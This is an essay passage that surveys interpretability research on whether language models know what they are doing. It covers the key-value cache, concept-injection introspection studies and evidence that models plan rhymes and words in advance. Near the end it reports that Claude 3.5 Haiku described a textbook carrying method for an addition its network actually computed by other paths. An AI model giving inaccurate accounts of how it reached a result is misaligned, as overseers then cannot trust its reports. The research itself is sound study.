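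Skill also helps answer the charge that practical knowledge is mysterious. Campbell argues that we need evidence to bring our judgements into line with the facts, but in practical knowledge the performance has to come into line with the judgement. If I think I am drinking my coffee and you tell me that it's yours, I put down your cup and pick up mine. Campbell concludes that practical knowledge involves intention in the way that other knowledge involves belief. To allow for this, she adopts John Hyman's account of knowledge as the ability to use a fact as a reason. A belief can give someone that ability, and Campbell suggests that an intention can too.

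This explains where the fault lies when judgement and performance disagree, but not why they usually agree. If they agreed only by luck, the agent wouldn't know what she was doing. The typist's skill explains the agreement, because she reliably types what she means to type and corrects most of her slips. The man directing the unseen building depends on his workers as the typist depends on her skill. His claim to know what is being built isn't very mysterious if they reliably do what he tells them. Even good orders don't give him that knowledge if the workers have all gone home.

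Newstead describes a related argument, adapted from Christopher Peacocke, that compares agents with perceivers. We are entitled to trust our eyes unless we have reason to think something is wrong, and we are similarly entitled to assume that we are carrying out our intentions. Someone who has recently become paralysed, and isn't sure what she can still move, loses this entitlement. Newstead thinks the argument works for movements in progress but not for plans. It doesn't explain how I know I am going to buy apples tomorrow.

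### Why the bent knee isn't enough

All three readings exclude the woman at the desk, whose knowledge comes from the position of her knee. If she thinks her knee is straight when it is bent, the error is in her judgement, and she has no reason to straighten her leg to make the judgement true. John McDowell, who thinks that knowledge of one's own body is closely tied to agency, also accepts that this knowledge isn't the cause of what it understands.

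Hanna Pickard proposes that people know their actions through body sense, the awareness of posture and movement from the inside. Newstead replies that this awareness comes too late. Feedback from the body takes some 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, whereas a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she is going to write before she starts. People's knowledge may not be so exactly timed, but Newstead also makes the better objection that body sense gives the wrong descriptions of actions. Body sense lets the teacher feel how her arm is moving, but what she knows is that she is writing a certain sentence.

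Schwenkler holds, against Anscombe, that practical knowledge can depend on perception. The man buying butter is a good example, since he reads the packet and uses what he reads to get the shopping right. If Schwenkler is correct, the first premise of the transcript argument is true only when "observation" means passively registering what happens and excludes perception that guides the action.

### Four tests for practical knowledge

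The readings disagree about what kind of cause practical knowledge is, but together they support four tests. An agent's state must pass all four to be practical knowledge of a given action.

| Test | Main support | What fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Production: the state helps to bring the action about and keep it on course | Efficient causation and skill | The leaves' thoughts about where they are going |
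| Error: if the state and the action don't match, the mistake is in the doing | Formal causation and skill | The detective's record |
| Description: the state represents the action as an action of a certain kind | Formal causation, and efficient causation where the cause has content | A twitch in a muscle that starts an arm moving |
| Expression: the agent can express the state in answer to "What are you doing?" | Formal causation | A typist's unnoticed adjustment of one finger |

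The production test has to include guidance, or the philosopher's intention to knock over his glass would pass the test even when it worked by making his hand shake. The error test is harder for Velleman and Setiya than for the others. They treat intentions as a kind of belief, and when a belief doesn't match the facts, the mistake is normally in the belief. They could reply that this belief also sets a goal, but then the goal explains why the mistake is in the action.

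An efficient cause could guide an action without the agent being able to say anything about it, and much of a skilled person's control is like that. The expression test therefore depends mainly on the formal reading, on which an action is intentional under the descriptions the agent can give. The agent's answer must also express the state that guides the action. If the indifferent gardener says "I'm poisoning them", he is telling the truth but not expressing anything he uses to guide the poisoning.

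The four tests apply to one state and one description at a time. In Anscombe's story, the man at the pump casts a shadow that looks like a face. He may notice this and mention it when asked what he is doing, but his intention to fill the cistern keeps his arm moving. No single state of his passes all four tests for "casting a shadow like a face" unless he starts pumping in a way that keeps the face there.

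A state can pass this test and still not be knowledge, as with the writer whose pen has run dry. He knows what he is writing only if the words are appearing on the page and he isn't right by accident.

An agent that fails a test may still be acting intentionally. Anscombe recognizes intention in animals, which can't tell anyone what they are doing. Shepherd and Carter argue that even people in control of their intentional actions may lack practical knowledge of them.

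## What passes from one step to the next besides the text

Sampling sends one token back to the network at each step, but the network also uses intermediate results from its work on every earlier token. These results are not text, so the second premise of the transcript argument, that a model has only the text in its input to go on, is right only about what sampling sends back.

### Keys, values and the cache

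At every position in the text, the network works on a long list of numbers, the residual stream. The list starts as a representation of the token, and each layer of the network adds something to it. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the list has 8,192 numbers and the network has 80 layers. Information moves between positions only through attention, which works as follows in each layer:

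1. From the residual stream at the current position, the layer calculates three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the query with the key at the current position and at every earlier position. The comparison multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, so the score is high when the lists line up.
3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one.
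4. It mixes the values from all these positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result, after a further transformation, to the residual stream.

In symbols, if q, k and v are the query, key and value and d is the length of a key, the weight that position i gives to position j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d), with m running from 1 to i,

and the mixture is Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units known as attention heads.

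In the renaming example, suppose the model is starting to answer "What are you doing?" A query at the newest position may match keys at the positions of the edit command, and attention then brings in the values from those positions. Those values may encode more than the words of the command, because the network calculated them from a residual stream that could already combine the command with the programmer's request and anything else earlier layers had computed.

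Attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so adding tokens to the end of the text doesn't change the keys and values at earlier positions. Software therefore stores these in a key-value cache rather than calculating them again at every step.

### How much the cache holds

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the choice of one token carries at most log₂ 128,000 bits, or just under 17. The cache entry for that token is far bigger. In the 70-billion-parameter model, each of the 80 layers stores eight keys and eight values per token, and *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast models can generate text, gives the length of each as 128. That makes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers, or about 2.6 million bits at 16 bits per number. Some models store less, such as DeepSeek V3, which by the figures in *LIMINAL* stores 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers, or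 about 35,000 per token.

This comparison is a little misleading, because storage space isn't the same as information. The network calculates the entry for the tenth token from ten tokens and from weights that are the same in every conversation. So the entry can't have more possible values than there are sequences of ten tokens, and ten tokens carry at most 170 bits. The cache spares later steps from repeating earlier calculations, but it adds no information about the conversation.

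*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) summarizes an argument by a writer known as janus. In a language model, information moves up through the layers at one position, and from earlier positions to later ones through keys and values. It can take these steps in any order, so there are C(m+n, n) routes between two points that are n layers and m positions apart, or 184,756 for ten layers and ten positions. Janus concludes that it is wrong to say that language models can't, in principle, introspect on their earlier internal states. The argument does show that the architecture allows this, but we can infer little from the number of routes about what information they carry, and a network could have all these routes without using them to report on itself.

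### Two limits

The cache never carries a result to a lower layer. Each layer calculates its keys and values from the residual stream as it enters that layer, so a result that first appears in layer 70 is available to later positions only from layer 71 up. What the last layer adds never enters the cache and affects only the probabilities from which sampling draws the next token. Suppose the network gives "renaming" a probability of 60 per cent and "changing" 30 per cent, and sampling draws "changing". The cache may contain most of what led to those probabilities, but it can't contain the result of the draw, which later steps get from the token itself.

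The other limit is that, if nobody interferes, the tokens and the weights determine the contents of the cache. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) tested this by discarding the cache and recalculating everything from the beginning. When the system always picked the most probable token, every model in the study produced exactly the same text as it had with the cache. Anyone who has the model and the transcript can restore the cache, apart from small rounding differences.

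### Is the cache just a reading of the transcript?

The second limit supports a strong argument that it is. If a second copy of the model, which has done none of the work, reads the renaming transcript, it builds the same cache and gives the same answer to "What are you doing?" with the same probabilities. The copy learned of the renaming by reading, and since nothing inside the original is different, it is hard to see how the original could know of it in a better way.

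If someone replaces the model's edit command with one that deletes `load_config`, the software has to recalculate every key and value from that point on. The new cache is the same as if the model had written the deletion itself. Only the entries from before the command were computed when the model was about to write something else, and Lindsey's experiments with prefilled words depend on the mismatch between those entries and the substituted text.

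But the argument from the copy may prove too much. A perfect duplicate of a person would seem to remember a childhood it never had, yet nobody concludes from this that the rest of us know our childhoods by hearsay. A defender of the transcript argument can reply that duplicating a person requires copying a brain, while duplicating the model's state requires only a text. Duplicating that state also requires the model's weights, though, because a different model or a human reader given the same transcript wouldn't end up with the same cache.

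The order of events also differs. When the model first wrote the command, the network calculated these keys and values on the way to choosing each next token, so they helped to produce the words. The copy's cache contains the same numbers, but like a reader's impressions of a finished text, it came too late to help produce them. This difference could matter because practical knowledge is supposed to be a cause of what it understands, though having helped to cause something is not enough for knowing about it.

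In a post about their study, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues call the cache a "persistent hidden state", while granting that recalculating it would make no difference from the model's point of view. Both points seem right. The transcript argument's premise is true of where a model's information about a conversation comes from, but not of what the model uses when it answers. This doesn't settle whether the cache belongs to the agent or is a record that the agent uses. In an ordinary conversation, it is hard to tell how much an answer depends on the stored states, because the text and the states always go together. An experimenter can separate them by changing the cache without changing the text.

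### A concept injected and then removed

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available model with 64 layers. They built on an earlier test by vgel, described in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*. They used concept injection, which means adding to the model's activations a pattern that stands for a concept. To find the pattern for cats, they compared the activations after "Please talk about cats" with those after "Please talk about anything". When they added this pattern while the model was writing, the model brought up cats unprompted.

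In the main experiment they never let the model write with the pattern in place. The procedure had four steps:

1. They added the pattern in layers 21 to 42 while the network processed the first user message and a fixed reply, which consisted of a pair of brackets. This left altered keys and values in the cache.
2. They removed the pattern.
3. They added a second user message, which asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message, and the opening of an answer, "The answer is".
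4. They read off the probability that the next token would be "yes".

The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model couldn't have inferred anything from strange words in its own output. The injected pattern was also no longer acting on the network by the time the question was asked. Any difference in the answer therefore had to come through the cache.

With a plain description of the set-up, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. When the researchers added a document containing janus's argument and the abstract of Lindsey's paper to the first message, the probability was 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one, averaged over nine concepts. The document also gave the researchers more text to inject into, but filler text of the same length had only a minor effect with this question.

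Injection might just make a model say "yes" more often, and it does seem to unsettle answers the model is unsure of. The probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points for questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. It moved by up to 8 points for matters of opinion, such as pineapple on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points for questions that rest on popular misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, it moved more for the misconception questions than for the question about injection. Random patterns of the same size raised "yes" to the question about injection by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concepts in the same conditions.

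The researchers also tested whether the cache carried information about which concept they had injected. They gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, in a new order each time, and asked for a number. They measured the result in bits of mutual information, where 0 means the answers have nothing to do with the injected concept and 3.17 means perfect identification. They recovered 0.61 bits with the plain description and 1.05 with the document. The best of their 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, and all of them gave at least 0.52.

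The accuracy behind these averages varied widely between concepts. With the best prompt, the answers were right 99.9 per cent of the time for programming and 89 per cent for death, but never for cats or bread. With the document about introspection, "programming" made up 43 per cent of all answers and "truth" another 32 per cent, whatever the injected concept. The researchers took these answers from layer 62, not from the model's actual output. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final read-out step to an earlier layer to see which token is ahead there. Most of the information about the concept disappeared in the last two layers. The signal for "yes" appeared around layer 48, came close to 100 per cent around layer 60 in the best conditions, and then also fell sharply.

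The results depended heavily on the prompt. When asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the model was right 68 to 84 per cent of the time (chance is 50 per cent), and it did best with meaningless filler text. When the researchers falsely told the model that they had retrained its weights, it did about as well as with the true description. A poetic document about salience made the model say "yes" 47 per cent of the time without any injection, and less often with one. The same document did not help every model. The table shows accuracy with the true description of the injection.

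| Model | No document | Document about introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama did worse with the document because it then reported an injection in 97 per cent of the trials that had none.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe their finding as "concept-specific intervention reporting" and say that none of their results requires the model to represent its own state as a state. The finding still refutes the second premise if "only" is meant strictly, because the same text led to different answers, but it doesn't show that the model knew anything about itself.

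### Noticing that something is wrong

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) doubt that models recognize what researchers have injected. They tested two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers, and Llama in up to 31.7 per cent. Neither model reported an injection in the 80 trials without one. But they named the right concept in at most about 14 per cent of coherent answers. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four.

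Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They argue that a mechanism sensitive to content should produce wrong guesses that are close to the truth, and guessing "apple" when the answer is "algorithms" isn't close. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Their grading instructions counted any related concept as correct, so the wrong guesses could hardly have included near misses.

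Their other experiments are more persuasive. In one, they replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the name of the injected concept, so that the word was already in the text. This improved Qwen's naming of the concept by up to 17.7 points, but its detection of the injection by only up to 11.4. In another, they stopped injecting before the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but when the injection had been in the later layers, the model mentioned the concept much less often. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones, perhaps because the continuing injection took time to steer the model away from "apple".

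Lederman and Mahowald also ran controls. While injecting a concept into Qwen, they asked it whether another model, whose conversation they quoted, had received an injection. At many layers Qwen said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. At one of the better layers, it also said in 29 per cent of trials that it could feel its hands, and in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than either of these, so Lederman and Mahowald still think there is something to explain. But they have withdrawn an earlier claim that the gap between Qwen's answers about itself and about the other model showed direct access. A longer prompt about Qwen itself also lowered the rates, so prompt length could account for much of the gap.

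They reply to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues that the cache experiment shows only that the effects of an injection persist, which can happen without the model recognizing them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, and the remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. Picking the right number from a shuffled list requires some information about content, so an alarm that carries no such information can't explain that result. But the information might influence the answer without being part of what the model detects.

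*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a doubt that bears more directly on the transcript argument. The study added trials that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Models that had reported injections also reported one in these trials. When asked to choose between a manipulation of the text, an intervention on their "thoughts" and no intervention, the models couldn't reliably tell the first two apart. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that an odd prompt also changes the internal states, so the models may have access to those states and be confused about the source. But if a model can't tell something it has read from something that happened inside it, its access to its internal states doesn't yet look like a separate way of knowing about itself.

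### The entropy objection

*Introspection or entropy?* offers a simpler explanation, based on tests of 14 open models: injection disturbs the network and makes all its answers less certain. If "no" was almost certain before, "yes" becomes more likely, whatever the question. When the questions were reversed so that "yes" was the obvious answer, injection often pushed the models towards "no". The models were also no more likely to report a thought about oceans when the injected concept was oceans than when it was masquerades. On this account, models name the right concept only because the injection continues while they write, which makes the concept's name more likely.

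In the comments, a defender of the cache experiment replied that it removes the pattern before the question, so the pattern can't be boosting the concept's name at that point. This answers the second half of the objection. The first half is harder to assess, because a small change in probability near zero can be a large change in the odds. In vgel's original test, injecting "cat" raised the average probability of "yes" on factual questions only from 0.001 to 0.005 per cent, but that is a fivefold increase in the odds. With the plain description of the set-up, the odds of reporting an injection rose only about 3.5-fold, so this result proves little. With the document about introspection, they rose about 150-fold, which a general loss of certainty doesn't easily explain.

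Replications have had mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials with one of the two models in which Lederman and Mahowald found the effect. Lederman and Mahowald had found much less of it at lower injection strengths, so the settings may matter a good deal.

### From a trace to a report

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, traced how a change at one position can affect a later answer. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens and asked the model which one, or whether there had been no injection. Three small models named the right token in 44 to 66 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten. In each model, one or two attention heads in a later layer guided the choice. Injection made these heads attend more to the token just after the altered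 one, and when the researchers redirected their attention to a different position, the model most often named that position instead. Other heads, in the middle layers, influenced whether the model reported an injection at all. The reports therefore depended on attention to what the network had computed at earlier positions, although the change was not visible in the text.

A network's architecture lets it carry such traces without any training, but the ability to report them comes later. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the activations at one of nine sentences in a list, using networks with random weights. A simple classifier using only the activations just after the list identified the sentence 31.5 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. After 256 more tokens, it was still right 21.5 per cent of the time. In a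 32-billion-parameter model early in its training, a similar classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of that training, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time.

All these experiments put something foreign into the network, often a pattern much stronger than normal activity. Vgel and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that a model that can detect an injected concept can also access its own natural activations. This is plausible because attention reads both in the same way. But a model could learn to detect large disturbances without being able to report anything about its normal states, just as people can feel a cramp in a muscle without being able to describe how the muscle normally works. The renaming agent has no such disturbance to detect when it says what it is doing. Its cache can give it more information than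 another reader could get from the text only if the network has already computed something about the task that the command doesn't state.

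## Evidence that models represent words before they write them

The best evidence that a language model works out something about its coming output, beyond what the text already states, comes from rhyming couplets. The second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first, and the words before it have to make that ending sensible. A poet might choose the ending first and write towards it, or start the line and look for a rhyme at the end. Because language models write one token at a time, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, guessed that Claude wrote word by word without much forethought.

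### What counts as planning

A model plans for a later word, in the strict sense, if a representation of that word is active at an earlier position and causes the model both to write the word later and to write words in between that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call the first effect forward planning and the second backward planning. A model improvises if it selects the word only when it reaches that word's position.

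Both effects are necessary. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model would have written "is" anyway, so it didn't choose "is" to prepare for "Austin".

Researchers often look for such representations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information can be read from the activations, but the network may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, though writing the sequence takes no planning. A probe can also get the right answer indirectly. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, found that when a model had picked one of a few options, a probe could use elimination to identify an option the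 model hadn't picked. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its activations and see whether the output changes.

Earlier work mostly tested whether later tokens could be decoded from a model's activations. Pal and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could predict tokens up to four positions ahead, though only from some layers. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked why activations contain this information. The network may compute something because it will help with later tokens, which they called pre-caching, or what it computes for the next token may happen to help with later ones too, which they called breadcrumbs. They found little sign of pre-caching in small models and a modest amount in larger ones.

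### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, went further by intervening. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku (released in October 2024) the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how it arrived at "rabbit", they used a second network that imitates parts of the model and breaks the model's activations down into 30 million features. Each feature tends to be active for one recognizable thing, such as a word, a sound or a kind of phrase.

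The important features were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These strengthened features at the end of the second line that made the model write "rabbit".

The researchers then suppressed the feature for "rabbit" at the line break, and the model tended to end with "habit" instead, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also tried suppressing both candidates and adding a feature for "green" at each token in turn. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break.

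The intervention also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a", and so helped produce the word "like". Suppressing "rabbit" made the model switch to wording that suited "habit". The couplet therefore meets both parts of the definition.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position, and the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. After a line about the silver moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One sample line for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

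When the model reaches the line break, the word "rabbit" is not in the transcript, but a representation of it already affects what the model will write. As with the key-value cache, the second premise of the transcript argument correctly describes where the model's information comes from but leaves out some of what the model uses.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed the features. They say their tracing method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their examples show that a mechanism exists in certain cases but not how common it is.

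### A different route to the same rhyme

Other models can write a decent second line without planning it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

Nainani and colleagues count a feature as part of a plan for a later token if it favours that token and if suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and makes the later token disappear. They count the model as improvising if suppressing the feature makes a difference only just before the later token. No feature in Gemma's couplet passed the test for planning. The features that favoured "habit" mattered only at the last step, where the sound of the first line and words of compulsion such as "had to grab" together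 led Gemma to write it.

The same model did seem to plan when it wrote code. On 60 short programming tasks that it could solve, the researchers classified it as planning on 13 and improvising on 11, and could not classify the other 36. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, which in Python requires an extra instruction ending in `x[1]`. Before the model wrote the comma that introduces this instruction, a feature that favoured the later "1" was active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

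This is suggestive, but the three effects aren't independent. Once the model closes the bracket, there is no place for the "1", so a feature that affected only the choice between comma and bracket could also pass the test. In another task, about a formula for tetrahedral numbers, the researchers traced a plan for the "2" in the formula back to the word "find" near the start of the prompt. That word seems to come before the prompt says what the program should find. If so, the network couldn't yet have had a plan for this formula, because each position draws only on itself and earlier ones. The test would then be picking up some features that aren't plans.

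Nainani and colleagues also tested the model before instruction tuning, a form of post-training. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral numbers, it had features for the correct "2" and for an incorrect minus sign, and it got the formula right once the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign. They conclude that instruction tuning improves how the model chooses among plans but doesn't create the ability to plan.

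### Changing the rhyme in open models

The largest survey so far is more favorable to the idea that models represent words before they write them. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used concept injection, which they call steering, with a rhyme as the concept. For example, they took the average difference between a model's activations on lines that rhyme with "pain" and lines that rhyme with "sick", and added it at a single position while the model was reading a "sick" line. When they added it at the last word of the first line, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

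Maar and colleagues also checked whether the earlier words in the second line led up to the rhyme. They removed the last word from each second line a model had written and asked the model to supply it without showing it the first line. For example, a prompt might be only "And stood for years, enduring every". Even with no first line to rhyme with, every model supplied a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the lines had been written under steering, the models supplied words from the new rhyme family at a similar rate. In a separate test with questions, steering towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye" also made the models write "a" more often and "an" less often.

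They conclude that planning is universal in these models, even those with only one billion parameters. That is hard to reconcile with Gemma's improvised "habit", but part of the disagreement comes from their intervening on the last word of the first line, which the model has to rhyme with. If researchers make the representation of "brick" resemble that of "pain", even a model that only looks back at that word when it needs a rhyme will rhyme with "pain". The test with the missing last word is better evidence, but planning a word or two ahead could explain much of it. In one of their couplets, steering made the model prefer "quite sick" to "in vain", which requires planning only one word ahead.

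Hanna and Ameisen looked at preparation more closely in five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest test, the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". A model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an". Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" reliably where it was needed, while the two smallest always wrote "a". The models with four and eight billion parameters often failed, but they did much better when the researchers made the models' "accountant" features five times as strong. These models seem to have already had some of the mechanism but used it too weakly.

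The results for couplets were less clear. When the researchers steered the models towards a new rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models produced it about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60 per cent for the largest. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too. To test whether these words were better preparation for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the original and the steered lines and had the model finish both while still under steering. It produced the new rhyme about equally often, so the new wording didn't seem to help. However, the continued steering pushed the model towards that rhyme in both cases and may have hidden a small benefit.

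Larger models did adapt their wording in ordinary prose. Hanna and Ameisen strengthened features for particular words, such as "night" or "dream", while the models continued simple children's stories. The larger the model, the more often it built a fitting phrase, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". Even so, few outputs made sense and also led up to the word before using it. The researchers conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even at 14 billion parameters.

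### Information at the line break that models don't use

Ma and Rui (2026) compared decoding with intervention in *Where's the Plan?*. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model would write it. These probes worked well in the largest models of all three families tested (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), and they outperformed probes at later positions in the line. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words.

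They then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. For instance, they ran a model on a line ending in "fear", copied its activations at one position, and pasted them into a run on a line ending in "fright". If the model's next line then rhymed with "fear", the model was relying on the information at that position. The table shows how often this happened when they replaced the activations in all layers at once.

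| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the line break much. In its early layers, the first line's last word had the most influence on the rhyme, but around layer 30 of 62 the line break became more influential. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. The other models still relied on the last word when producing the rhyme, even though a probe could detect the rhyme at the line break. Perhaps attention had copied the information there, but later computation didn't use it.

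These figures are rough because they come from only five pairs of first lines, with 20 samples each. But Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in just two models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Size alone can't explain this, since Llama has 70 billion parameters and shows no such effect. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their patching experiment tests forward planning but not whether the words in between prepare for the rhyme.

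### A replication at a different position

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to reproduce the result from Claude in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one test, Gemma had to finish a four-line poem whose last line began "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words like "about" and added a feature for "around", one position at a time. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 at almost every position but rose to 0.457 at the last one.

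This has the sharp peak that Lindsey and colleagues had found, and Jacopin first presented it as the same planning site. In July 2026 he added a correction saying that the peak is at the final token of the prompt, just before the model writes the rhyming word, and that interventions at the line break have no effect in these models. No words come between that token and the rhyming word, so there was nothing for a plan to shape. Nainani and colleagues would call it improvising when a feature for "around" matters only as the model is about to write "around".

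Jacopin calls this prolepsis, from the Greek for taking something beforehand. The network commits to an answer in its early layers, attention heads carry it forward, and no later layer reverses it, even if it is wrong. He found a similar pattern when Llama recalled facts. "Early" refers to layers within a forward pass, not positions in the text, so a network could show prolepsis at every token without representing any word beyond the next one.

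### How far ahead

For longer stretches of text, most of the evidence comes from decoding models' activations, and it shows them representing only a short distance ahead. *ParaScopes* (2025) reports that Llama 3.2 3B's activations at a paragraph break carry about as much information about the next paragraph as its first five to ten tokens do. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the distance is short when a model produces text from a formal grammar and longer when it has to find a path. On short paths, the activations also carried 7.6 times as much information about a correct route the model didn't take as about an unrelated one.

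In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. One task was to say whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. A probe trained to predict the final answer stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy, which is chance, until the model had counted the last digit, and then jumped to 97 per cent. There was probably no answer to detect earlier, since the models couldn't do this task without writing out the steps. On questions of general knowledge, a probe could often roughly predict the answer from the first few tokens, but its predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped the reasoning.

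Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, tested for lookahead over a longer span, using 2,000 stories from four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. They sorted the main events by whether each changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of one event, a probe could predict the types of at least the next four better than chance, but it outperformed text-only predictors only on the next event. For later events, the probe may have been picking up what an attentive reader could also guess from the story so far.

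Jung and colleagues added a pattern for social events to one of the models, OLMo, throughout a story. The share of such events rose by 17 percentage points, and it fell by 24 when they subtracted the pattern instead. The same method failed in Gemma, though the probe had worked well there. Even the OLMo result doesn't show that the model's state at one moment normally determines what happens next, because the intervention ran through the whole story.

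Model size matters in many of these studies, but nobody has shown that look-ahead increases steadily with size. The experiments that changed activations used either open models with at most 70 billion parameters or Claude 3.5 Haiku, all far less capable than today's leading models.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that translates activations into ordinary English. One network writes a description of an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that this method shows Claude Opus 4.6 planning in advance to end the carrot couplet with "rabbit". This suggests the earlier finding wasn't peculiar to Haiku. But describing an activation is a form of decoding, and only an intervention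 can show whether the model uses what the description mentions.

Less is known about planning in long agent tasks. A coding agent may work for hours, but it does much of its planning in plain text. The renaming agent could write in its transcript that it will run the tests after the edit, then read this later. No experiment described here shows that an agent keeps an unwritten plan for that long. Hanna and Ameisen give a reason why newer agents might plan further ahead than the models they studied. In ordinary training, a network always receives the correct previous token, so there is little penalty for preparing badly. When it learns from its own output, as in reinforcement learning, it must continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage planning.

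### Expecting a word and knowing that one will write it

Even if a model represents "rabbit" at the line break and writes towards it, it may not know that it is going to write "rabbit". The features themselves don't indicate who will write the word. Lindsey and colleagues note that the "green" feature they inserted is active over the word "green" in various contexts, and Hanna and Ameisen likewise found that their planning features just represent the planned word. The network also had features for "habit" active at the same time as those for "rabbit", but it wrote only one of the two words.

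Sion draws on psychologists' distinction between predicting something and intending it. Someone who hears a friend recite the line about the carrot may expect "rabbit" without intending to say anything. Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, so a model might likewise represent "rabbit" when predicting a human poet's next line. None of the couplet experiments compares this case with one in which the model writes the line itself. The only difference may be that the representation helps produce the word when the model is writing.

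A state can also guide a model's output without being available to the model when it describes what it did. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the sum while another worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

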